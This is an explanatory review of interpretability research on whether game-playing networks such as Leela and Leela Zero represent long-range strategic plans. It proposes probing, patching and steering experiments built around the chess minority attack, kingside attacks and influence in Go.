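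AlphaZero wouldn't need a plan to swarm the enemy king as Sadler observed. Sadler attributes the swarming to dynamic play that maximises the activity and mobility of AlphaZero's pieces. A program that rated active pieces and an exposed enemy king highly on every turn would tend to bring its pieces towards that king. This style can last throughout every game without any goal specific to the position.

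The knight's journey is harder to explain as a general preference, because AlphaZero lost two pawns before the journey brought any visible benefit. But AlphaZero was using its tree search, which may have calculated the knight's whole route to the king. The game is therefore poor evidence about what the network alone represented.

### Does a good forecast require a represented future?

The toy example supplies the forecasts, but producing them may be the hard part. A rook on b1 helps only if White can advance the b-pawn and Black has no good reply, such as a timely counterattack in the centre. Almost every game reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't have memorised an average result for each. One way to forecast accurately would be to estimate p, the chance of a weak pawn. A network that did this would represent the attack's intended result, and its choice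 of move would depend on that representation.

There is some evidence that good evaluation can involve looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues measured look-ahead by its effect on the choice of move, but they found it in the part of Leela's network that the policy and value heads share, so the value head's forecast could use it too. They think the network of Ruoss and colleagues may also look ahead internally. Tests of small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers slightly support this. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with two layers, 79.5 with eight and 81.3 with 16, but fell back to 79.5 with 32. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that extra layers could let a network run more steps of an internal search, although the layers could also help with other calculations.

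*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess model that learned during training to look ahead. In an example puzzle, the model handled an exchange of pieces correctly, while an ordinary transformer misjudged the exchange and chose a worse move.

All this evidence comes from tactical positions, where the value of a move depends on a few exact replies. In a minority attack, the network might forecast well from features already on the board, such as the pawn structure and which side controls b5, much as Leela Zero appears to judge ladders.

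### A plan in the weights

A network could also have learned a plan during training without representing it during play. Leela's policy head learns to reproduce the results of a search, and Miłosz and colleagues describe a single pass through the network as a distilled approximation of that search.

This can work even if the search never reached the capture of the weak pawn. Early in training, the search might find a position a few plies ahead that the value head already rates highly and in which Black has a weak pawn. The policy head then learns the move that leads there. In later rounds, the search can start further back and rely on what the network has already learned. Eventually the network plays the rook to b1 because of the weak pawn, meaning that it would not otherwise have learned the move, but its activations at that moment might contain nothing about a weak pawn.

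Cummins distinguishes between reasoning from what one knows and merely executing a rule, using the example of appliance repair. A novice knows that an unplugged appliance won't start and works out that the plug needs checking. An expert simply follows the rule of checking the plug when an appliance won't start. The two tend to make different mistakes. Cummins argues that a system which merely executes a rule doesn't believe it, any more than a rubber band believes it should stretch when pulled. Even so, the rule is information in the system and helps explain what the system does.

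A neural network's weights are roughly like instructions and its activations roughly like data, though the division is less neat than in the programs Cummins discusses. By this standard, a minority attack that existed only in the weights would be a skill rather than a plan. The network could carry it out well in familiar positions, but might continue the attack after the reason for it had gone, unless training had covered the exception. The forgotten puzzles, in which Leela's bias toward safe moves overrides a winning sacrifice, may contain errors of this kind.

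## Why have the findings stayed tactical?

Nobody has found a long-range strategic plan in a chess or Go network. The networks may not have any, since accurate evaluations alone could produce moves that look planned. But the usual methods work best on forced lines, so they could easily have missed a plan.

### How many studies deal with plans

This may be partly because few researchers have looked for long-range plans. Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed 84 groups of studies, each combining different versions of the same work. Of these groups, 24 dealt with look-ahead and 17 with strategic planning. They counted work on concrete continuations as look-ahead, and work on longer-term goals that organise a series of moves as planning. The table breaks these down by type of system. Many groups involve more than one type, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

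| Type of system | Groups of studies | Look-ahead | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 38 | 6 | 3 |
| Conventional engines | 37 | 13 | 7 |
| Neural or self-taught systems | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Language models | 28 | 10 | 8 |
| Hybrid systems | 19 | 5 | 3 |

Look-ahead leads in every row, but only by eight groups to six for neural systems. The survey had no independent second coder, and a few different judgements could close that gap. Ciancarini and Pareschi applied a strict rule, under which a strong move never counted as evidence of planning. But their count does not separate the few studies that test for planning directly, for example by inspecting a network's computation, from those that leave it untested, so the six neural groups cannot all be read as searches for a plan inside a network. The shortage is not limited to research on networks, since even for human players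 only three groups of 38 dealt with strategic planning.

### Positions with one right answer

Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with one winning move and a known continuation because they had to know which future moves to look for. They also left out puzzles that Leela fails. Leela might be looking ahead along some other line in those puzzles, but they could hardly show it without knowing the line. Researchers nearly always have this problem in quiet positions. A network might be preparing a minority attack where Stockfish would advance in the centre, and researchers who looked for Stockfish's line in the network would find nothing.

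The studies by Cruz and by Sandmann and colleagues used only the same kind of position. The three studies' findings support one another, but they can't show what the network does when there is no combination to find.

Most positions in real games are less clear-cut. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, analysed about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Stockfish rated 64 per cent of them within one pawn of equality. In a simple model of expert play, the best line was hardest to follow in these positions, probably because they offer more reasonable moves. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) gives an example where Stockfish's top three moves lead to similar evaluations. It also points out that an engine with unlimited depth would evaluate every position as a win, a draw or a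 loss. If all three moves draw with perfect play, the position has no single correct move.

Some positional decisions have a clear best move. In a game discussed in *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023), Ding Liren could have made a pawn capture that changed the pawn structure. Stockfish rated it 0.77 of a pawn better than the next-best move, and Ding played neither. Researchers could collect such positions, but a clear first move doesn't guarantee a single continuation.

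Even two plausible lines are hard to study. Cruz found 609 puzzles for this purpose, but in half to two-thirds of them the network still noticeably preferred one of the two moves. A quiet position may have five reasonable moves with several replies to each, and no one has a patching experiment that can handle so many lines.

### A small change that flips the best move

Activation patching needs a small change to the board that has a large effect on the best move, and such changes are easy to find in tactical positions. The filters that Jenner and colleagues used guarantee that the winning move's log odds fall by at least 2.2, an effect large enough to trace to particular squares. Their program almost always found a suitable altered version of the position.

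Strategic advantages usually rest on several features, so a single change seldom reverses the choice of move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives the push to b4 a probability of 30 per cent in a quiet position, and that moving one Black knight closer to c6 lowers this to 22 per cent. The log odds fall by 0.42, which is less than the average effect of 0.55 for the most damaging of the 61 comparison squares in the puzzles. If the network also spreads its information about the pawn structure over b7, c6 and d5, patching one square at a time would detect only part of that drop.

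A bigger change would not solve the problem. Removing Black's c-pawn might well make the push to b4 pointless, but it would also change the material balance and open a column for the rooks, so the researcher could not tell which difference mattered.

The filters may also make strategic plans harder to find. Jenner and colleagues rejected any altered copy of a position in which the small network's log odds for the winning move fell by more than 0.2. A change to the pawn structure might lower even a small network's log odds by that much, in which case the filter would discard many of the changes that matter most for a strategic choice.

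### Goals are hard to label

The main look-ahead probe predicts one of 64 squares. This suits a forced line, but a goal such as "weaken the queenside" does not correspond to a single square. Suppose Black gets a weak pawn on c6 in 60 per cent of games from some position and on d5 in the other 40 per cent, depending on choices Black has yet to make. A probe that predicts only one square will be right at most 60 per cent of the time, even if the network represents the goal perfectly.

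Researchers could train a probe on the goal itself, but they would need thousands of positions labelled with the player's goal. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026), a study of chess strategies, reports that the chess literature has no systematic definitions of them. Writers often mix strategy with tactical motifs or describe it in intuitive language. Two annotators could easily disagree about whether White is playing a minority attack or just gaining space.

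Lin and colleagues' method extracts features from Leela's newer network automatically, without labels, but they wrote rules by hand to check what each feature means. One of the 21 features they list responds to squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one, which a short program can verify. A rule for "White is preparing to weaken the queenside" would be much harder to write. They also trace one candidate move at a time, so a goal shared by many moves would not stand out. They could not interpret some features, and they suggest that one reason may be their own limited grasp of whole-board characteristics. Some of these features could be strategic.

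### Why an exact line is the wrong thing to look for

Suppose a researcher tries to test for a long-range plan by checking whether a network represents the exact moves to come. If each ply is predictable with probability p, given that the earlier predictions were right, the chance of getting all n plies right is

P(n) = pⁿ

| Chance of predicting each ply | 3 plies | 7 plies | 20 plies | 40 plies |
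|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 93% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.80 | 51% | 21% | 1% | 0.01% |

Seirawan won Tal's c-pawn forty plies after the first push of the b-pawn. If the chance of predicting each ply correctly were 0.8, a prediction of the whole line made at the start would be right about once in 7,500 attempts.

Barthelemy uses a more general version of this formula, in which the chance can differ from ply to ply. The chance of finding the better of the top two moves is

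p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the difference between their evaluations and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably notice, about a tenth of a pawn for an expert. To reach 0.95, the best move must be better by about 0.29 of a pawn. A difference of 0.14 gives 0.8. In a combination the best move is often better by several pawns, so p is almost 1 and a long line stays predictable. In quiet positions the differences are often small, and p drops towards one half. It would drop further if the model allowed for more than two moves.

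This uncertainty comes from choices the players have not yet made, so improving the network cannot remove it. The order of moves adds to the uncertainty. White may be able to play rook to b1, pawn to b4 and pawn to a4 in any of six orders, depending on where Black's pieces stand. A test for only one order would count the other five as failures, although the plan is the same.

The result of a plan can be far more predictable than the moves that lead to it. Suppose a position has 100 possible lines of 20 plies, each with a 1 per cent chance of being played, and 70 of them leave Black with a weak pawn on the queenside. Predicting the weak pawn would be right 70 per cent of the time, even though predicting any one line would almost always be wrong. A researcher who looked only for exact lines would find nothing, even in a network with an excellent plan.

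### Starting with the clearest cases

Researchers also have good reasons to begin with tactics. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Du chose to study ladders because a definite procedure gives the answer. Du was following earlier work on the language model GPT-2, in which researchers had studied one narrow task, completing a sentence with the right person's name. Du chose ladders although, as the paper says, much of Go's beauty lies in global strategic thinking and a superhuman network is probably weighing the different regions of the board as well.

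Du's suggestions for further work are also algorithmic: identifying legal moves, saving stones that are down to one liberty, and counting territory. Counting territory is the closest of these to strategy, but Du proposes studying it just before the end of the game, when little remains to be decided.

Leela Zero has 10,240 components if each channel in each block is counted separately, compared with 156 in the GPT-2 study, and Du judged it impractical to map all the components relevant to even the ladder. A strategic judgement would probably involve more of the network, and researchers would have no simple correct answer to check it against. Tactical findings would therefore have come first whether or not the networks also hold plans.

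### Limits in the network itself

The network's design could be another reason. Leela's transformer has 15 layers, so each pass can do only a limited number of computations in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) draws on proofs that networks with a fixed number of layers, including transformers, can't solve certain problems that must be worked through step by step. These proofs concern problems that can grow without limit, but a chessboard always has 64 squares, so we can't work out from the proofs how many plies Leela can look ahead.

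Any link between the 15 layers and the weakening of the look-ahead signal at about seven plies is conjecture, and an experiment on much simpler tasks points the other way. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers with 2 to 12 layers on nested plans of varying depth. The depth of plan a network could solve in one pass depended on the depth of the plans it had trained on, not on its number of layers. The networks could solve deeper plans when those plans were split across several passes. Leela's look-ahead might likewise fade because long forced lines are uncommon in its training games, though nobody has tested this.

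*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) tested networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, and found that they solved somewhat more chess puzzles when they ran for more repetitions. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) found that some networks of this kind got much worse after about 70 repetitions, while an improved design kept its accuracy. Both studies used puzzles, so neither shows whether extra computation would improve strategic choices.

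A limit on how many plies a network can look ahead would restrict calculation more than planning, because the network could represent the aim of weakening c6 without working out the moves that achieve it.

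## What test would show that a network has a long-range plan?

White can weaken Black's queenside pawns by many different sequences of moves, so a test for a strategic plan has to look for the aim itself. A probe for that aim is the obvious tool, but there is a limit to what it can find. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied calculates its activations from the board alone, in the same way every time, so the activations can't contain any information about the future that the board lacks. In the notation of information theory,

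I(h(x); G) ≤ I(x; G)

Here x is the position, h(x) is the network's activations, and G is some later fact, such as whether Black ends up with a weak pawn. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds because anyone who has the position can run the network on it and then apply the probe.

A successful probe shows that the network has put information into a form that a simple calculation can extract. The raw board determines, in principle, whether White can force a weak pawn, but a probe with a few thousand weights can't compute it from the board. If the same small probe succeeds on layer 10, the earlier layers have computed most of the answer. This comparison only makes sense for small probes, since a large enough probe trained on the raw board would itself be a chess network. Success would not show that the network uses the information.

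### How researchers have defined strategy

Some older chess programs had explicit plans. Jacques Pitrat published "A Chess Combination Program Which Uses Plans" in 1977. *Using Plans in Chess* (Wilkins, 1979) described PARADISE, which used a large set of hand-written rules to find plans in a position. The plans then guided a search of only tens of positions. No probe is needed to find a plan in such a program, because its programmer decided how to store it. But both programs looked for tactical combinations. PARADISE worked on tactically sharp positions and found lines up to 19 plies long, so neither an explicit plan nor a long line is enough to make play strategic.

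Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, define a tactic as a rule that suggests moves whenever a position matches a pattern. They tested seven such rules on 325,830 positions. The rule for threatening a piece matched 96 per cent of the positions, and Stockfish, looking one ply ahead, rated the suggestions of all seven rules worse than random moves. A researcher who labels strategies should likewise check how often a label fits randomly chosen positions. A few rules of this kind could produce a minority attack. One might suggest pushing the b-pawn to b5 whenever White has a rook on b1 and a pawn on b4, without referring to the weak pawn that the attack aims to create.

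*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) defines a complete strategy as a mapping from every position to a move. By that definition every chess program has a strategy, even one that looks only one ply ahead. The definition is still useful because it covers positions the opponent could have reached but didn't. Cui and colleagues also found that telling a language model a puzzle's themes, such as a fork or king safety, usually helped very little, because a theme doesn't determine a move. A test for a plan therefore has to connect the plan's aim with the moves that serve it.

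*Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* comes closer to what chess players mean by strategy. It scores each position on seven dimensions: material, mobility, vulnerability, control of the centre, flow (how well the pieces coordinate), pressure on enemy pieces, and space. Each position is then a point, a game is a path through these points, and a strategy is a region. The method recognises a strategy when the path stays inside the region for consecutive moves while heading towards its centre. One way to write the second condition is

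(v_{t+1} − v_t) · (c − v_t) > 0

where v_t is the point after move t and c is the centre of the region. The product is positive when the latest step points towards the centre.

The evidence so far comes from two annotated games. In Mikhail Tal's 1962 game against Hecht, White's path stays in the "king attack" region for three consecutive moves after move 15, and the annotations describe an attack at that point. In a 1961 game by Tigran Petrosian, the path stays in the "positional sacrifice" region for two moves. The researchers set the boundaries by hand and have not tested them on a large collection of games. They also describe a king attack inconsistently, requiring low vulnerability in one passage and high vulnerability in another. None of the seven dimensions measures pawn structure, so the method might miss most of a minority attack.

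This approach treats an intention as movement over several turns, which a label on one position can't capture. But it relies only on the moves, and a network could produce the same moves through accurate evaluation alone.

The five tests below also treat an aim as a set of positions, but a computer can tell exactly which positions belong to the set. For the minority attack, the set contains every position in which Black has a pawn on c6 or d5 that no other Black pawn guards or could ever guard. The tests are ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

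### Predicting an aim twenty plies ahead

The weakest evidence for a long-range plan would be a probe that predicts, from a single position, an aim that the network reaches at least twenty plies later. Twenty plies is well beyond the look-ahead found in Leela and is a realistic length for a plan. When Petrosian played a minority attack against Nikolai Krogius in 1959, about twenty plies passed between the push to b4 and the break-up of Black's queenside pawns. The probe would have to do better than similar probes trained on simple board features and on a network with random weights.

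The Sokoban probes come closest to showing a long-range plan, since they predict box moves 50 steps ahead, but Sokoban has no opponent. Jenner and colleagues included a random-network control for their look-ahead probe, but the probe predicted only the third ply.

A probe could pass this test even if the network had no plan, because White so often plays the minority attack in the Carlsbad structure. Researchers could check this by letting a different strong program continue the games as White. A probe that detects this network's plan should predict this network's games better than the other program's. If it predicts both equally well, it has probably learned what usually happens in such positions.

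### Varying the opponent's replies

A plan, by definition, persists when the opponent's replies change. Cui and colleagues designed a procedure that researchers could adapt to test this. After each move by the player, a program selects up to three strong replies, has the player answer each one, and continues with the reply that the player handles worst. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the line. They show why varying the opponent's moves matters with an example from noughts and crosses, where a player who follows a fixed list of priorities can draw against a centre opening but lose to a corner opening.

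The procedure was applied to written strategies for 100 Lichess puzzles, not to a chess network's activations. The nearest equivalent inside a network is a Sokoban experiment in which Bush and colleagues changed the walls partway through a level and the network found new routes.

A stable probe result can mislead because pawn structure changes slowly. *Slow structures, fast degrees of freedom, and the morphology of chess openings* (Barthelemy and de Domenico, 2026) points out that pawns can't move back, whereas pieces can regroup quickly. A probe that reads only the pawn structure will therefore give the same result after most replies, whatever White is aiming for. The test needs to include some replies that ought to change White's aim. For example, if Black captures on b5, the target should move from c6 to d5, and if Black begins a dangerous attack on White's king, White's aim should change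 to defence.

### Following the aim from turn to turn

A plan should also last over many turns. If a network chose its aim independently on every turn and picked the queenside 80 per cent of the time, it would pick the queenside ten turns running in only 11 per cent of games (0.8¹⁰). A much higher rate would suggest that something connects the choices.

If the network pushes its pawn to b5, it may be responding to the board rather than following a stored aim, since a rook on b1 and a pawn on b4 already suggest that move. Researchers could remove this clue by putting the rook back on a1 and giving White some other useful move instead, then check whether the network returns to the queenside.

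Networks that take earlier positions as input allow a more direct test. If two games reach the same board after White has prepared a different plan in each, a network that carries its plan over should play on differently in the two games. The best existing evidence of this kind is from Sokoban, where erasing a network's stored routes greatly reduced the number of levels it solved.

### Making the aim impossible

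If White is preparing an attack because of its expected result, the preparation should become less likely when that result is out of reach. Two existing studies put a tactical result out of reach. Jenner and colleagues altered positions so that a winning move failed, and Du added a stone that broke a ladder. To test for a strategic aim, researchers would need one alteration that blocks the aim and another of similar size that leaves it possible.

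A drop in preparatory moves would not prove that the network represents the aim. A program that chooses moves only by forecasting their outcomes would also stop preparing, because the preparatory moves would no longer improve the outcome it forecasts.

Activation patching could help separate these explanations. Researchers would copy the activations that seem to represent the aim from the original position into the altered one. If the network's moves depend on that representation, the network should start preparing an attack that can no longer succeed. The patch must not also contain information about the next move, or it would produce the same effect by supplying that move directly.

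### Changing the aim inside the network

The strongest evidence would be a coordinated change over many moves after changing the network's represented aim but not the board. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a similar test for text. To count as planning a later word, a model must have an internal feature that encodes that word in advance. Suppressing the feature must also change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. If the feature affects only the step at which the word appears, they call this improvisation.

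The test can give different results for different models. Earlier researchers found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line that led to it. Nainani and colleagues gave the same opening line to a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and found that it improvised the rhyme. On programming tasks, Gemma planned in some places and improvised in others.

A test of whether a language model plans a later word is inconclusive if that word is already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature for it produces nonsense. Both problems could also arise in chess. If Black's c-pawn is already weak, a probe may be detecting the existing weakness rather than a plan. And if steering makes Leela give away pieces, the change in its play is little evidence about plans.

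Existing steering experiments in chess don't track an aim over the course of a game. Lin and colleagues measured a feature's effect as the change in the probability of one move, and Sandmann and colleagues steered a general tendency towards caution. In Sokoban, however, edits to the map redirected whole routes.

Even if an edit changes play over many moves, the network may not have a long-range plan. A direction that only makes b-pawn moves more likely would produce both b4 and b5. Better evidence would be an increase in different kinds of moves that serve the same purpose, such as moving a rook to b1 or exchanging the Black piece that guards b5. In a network without memory, the edit disappears after each move, so if researchers repeat it every turn, any persistence comes from their repetition.

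### A worked example: queenside or centre

The Carlsbad structure suits a full experiment because White has two good plans, the minority attack and an advance in the centre, usually with the pawn moves f3 and then e4. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

A program can tell the minority attack from the central advance by their pawn contacts. Barthelemy and de Domenico use the term "lever" for two opposing pawns that stand diagonally adjacent, so that each can capture the other. The minority attack creates a lever between White's pawn on b5 and Black's on c6, and the central advance creates one between e4 and d5.

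White can also combine the plans. In a 1995 game against Joël Lautier, Anatoly Karpov began a minority attack with b4 on move 20, pushed a pawn to e4 on move 25, and played b5 on move 27. Each position therefore needs separate scores for the queenside and the centre.

The starting positions can come from Lichess. Lin and colleagues report that its public database contains more than 7.4 billion rated games, so if only one game in 100,000 contained a suitable position, there would still be 74,000 positions. The researchers select 20,000 positions in which White has not yet moved the a-, b- or f-pawn or put a rook on b1. They keep only those where Stockfish's ratings of the two plans differ by no more than 0.2 pawns and it finds no quick win of material.

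Researchers also need to compare positions with similar piece placement. White often develops a knight to e2 instead of f3 when preparing the central advance, so a probe could predict the plan from the knight's position alone. Positions in which both sides' pawns match exactly may be scarce. Barthelemy and de Domenico found 435 different pawn arrangements among 619 opening positions after ten plies.

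The labels should come from the network's own games, because human games only show what people did. From each starting position, the network plays White's moves without search, always choosing its top move. Black's replies are drawn at random from the moves to which the network assigns a probability of at least 10 per cent. Playing 32 continuations of 40 plies from every position takes about 25.6 million passes through the network in total.

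The queenside score is the share of continuations in which the weak pawn first appears between plies 20 and 40. The centre score is the share in which White's pawn first reaches e4 in that period. The researchers set aside continuations in which either event happens sooner, so that a network can't score well by calculating a short line. With 32 continuations, the standard error of each score is at most about 9 percentage points.

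The researchers then train small probes to predict the scores from the network's activations and test them on positions from other games. One control uses the squares of the pieces and Barthelemy and de Domenico's pawn measures, such as how far the pawns have advanced and how many are blocked. Another uses a network with random weights. If the probe's r² were 0.60 on the trained network, 0.35 on the board features and 0.38 on the random network, the scores would be much easier to predict from the trained network than from either control.

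The researchers then follow the predicted scores over White's next ten turns. At each turn they try three replies by Black and continue with the one that lowers the queenside score most. They also include games in which Black captures on b5, to see whether the target moves to d5.

To make the minority attack much harder, the researchers put White's a-pawn on a4 and Black's on a5. If White pushes the b-pawn to b4, Black can capture it and no White pawn can recapture, so the b-pawn will rarely reach b5. Before using a position, they check with a strong engine that White can no longer create the weak pawn another way. As a control, they put the h-pawns on h4 and h5 instead.

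Suppose White plays a rook to b1 or a pawn to b4 within three moves in 30 per cent of the original positions. The rate is 12 per cent with the a-pawns moved and 27 per cent with the h-pawns moved. The drop due to blocking the aim is then

(30 − 12) − (30 − 27) = 15 percentage points

The researchers then patch the aim's activations from the original position into the position with the moved a-pawns and measure how much of the drop this reverses.

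For the final test, they take the direction v that the probe uses for the queenside aim. This direction may partly track who is winning, so they remove that part:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

where u is a direction of length 1 that predicts the value head's forecast. They add v′ to the activations on each of White's next ten turns, and count how many of the moves rook to b1, pawn to a4, pawn to b4 and pawn to b5 White plays, in any order. They also check whether White goes on to attack whichever pawn becomes weak. In separate runs, they add the direction for the central aim, random directions, and a direction that predicts only whether White's next move is a b-pawn push. They discard any setting that makes White's play much worse.

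The table shows what three hypotheses predict. Under the habit hypothesis, the network plays moves it has learned are typical for the structure. Under the evaluation hypothesis, it plays whichever move leads to the best predicted result. Under the represented-aim hypothesis, it chooses moves because they help create the weak pawn.

| Test | Habit | Evaluation | Represented aim |
|---|---|---|---|
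| Probe for the later weak pawn | Little better than the controls | May beat the controls | Beats the controls |
| Black captures on b5 | White may continue with the usual moves | White attacks d5 if this improves the forecast | The represented target moves to d5, and White attacks it |
| The a-pawns are moved | Small drop in preparation | Large drop | Large drop, which patching the aim reverses |
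| The aim is edited on every turn | No coordinated change | No coordinated change | White changes plan and adapts to Black's replies |

The last two rows matter most, because evaluation alone could produce the results in the first two. A network might use its estimate of the chance of a weak pawn only to forecast the outcome of the game. Raising that estimate would then make White's position look better whatever White played next, so it would not favour a rook move to b1 over other moves.

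If the edits have no effect, the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction or layer. They should therefore try the procedure first on a network that is known to have an aim. For example, they could train a small chess network with a memory and reward it for carrying out a plan, "queenside" or "centre", that is given only at the start of each game, so that the network has to store it. If the tests failed to find the aim in that network, a negative result for Leela would be very weak evidence that Leela has no aim.

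### A shorter test for a king attack

To test for a planned attack on the king, researchers could use positions in which White has castled queenside and Black kingside. They would first use an engine to remove positions with a forced mate or a quick win of material. White's aim would be to have a rook or queen, 20 to 40 plies later, on a column next to Black's king that contains no White pawn. This covers attacks on either the g- or the h-column.

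The pawn measures of Barthelemy and de Domenico need one change before they can be used as labels. They combine the a-, b-, f-, g- and h-columns in a single total, but researchers would have to count the two sides of the board separately for this test, because White's aim concerns only one side.

To test whether White is pushing its g- and h-pawns to attack Black's king on the kingside, researchers could move that king and its rook to where they would stand after castling queenside. White can still push the pawns, but the king is no longer on that side. If White pushes them just as often, the network was probably gaining space or following a habit. As a control, researchers could rearrange Black's pieces in a similar way but leave the king on the kingside.

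Black's counterattack tests whether the aim persists. After White spends a move or two on defence, a network that still has the aim should return to the attack if the attack is still sound. The final test would be to edit the aim in the network and see whether the pawn advances, the placing of the rooks and the exchange of defenders change. If only checks and captures increased, that would suggest the edit had just made the network more aggressive.

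### A shorter test for influence in Go

In Go, researchers could start from positions in which Black has given up a corner for a wall facing the middle of the board. Black would aim to gain from the empty area in front of the wall by surrounding it or trapping White's stones there. Leela Zero is a better subject than KataGo because KataGo's developer trained it directly to predict who will own each point. KataGo could still supply the labels by estimating who controls the area 60 plies later.

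The wall is already on the board, so a simple formula may predict much of the result. One such formula, used as a control, would give every stone an influence that fades with distance. To be evidence of a long-range plan, a probe of Leela Zero should do better than both this formula and a probe of a random network, especially when the use of the wall depends on a fight elsewhere.

Researchers could make the aim impossible by adding a small, safe White group in front of the wall. As a control, they would put the same group elsewhere on the board, where it has a similar effect on the score. If Black was relying on the wall, moves that drive weak White stones towards it should become less common only in the first case.

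For the last test, researchers would edit the network's representation of the area in front of the wall. If Black immediately played there, that would be weak evidence of a plan, because the edit might just make those points more attractive. It would be stronger evidence if Black attacked a distant White group from the far side, so that the group had to run towards the wall, and kept up the attack after different White replies. Because Leela Zero's input includes recent turns, researchers could also reach the same board through two realistic move orders and check whether Black's earlier play affects the choice of plan.
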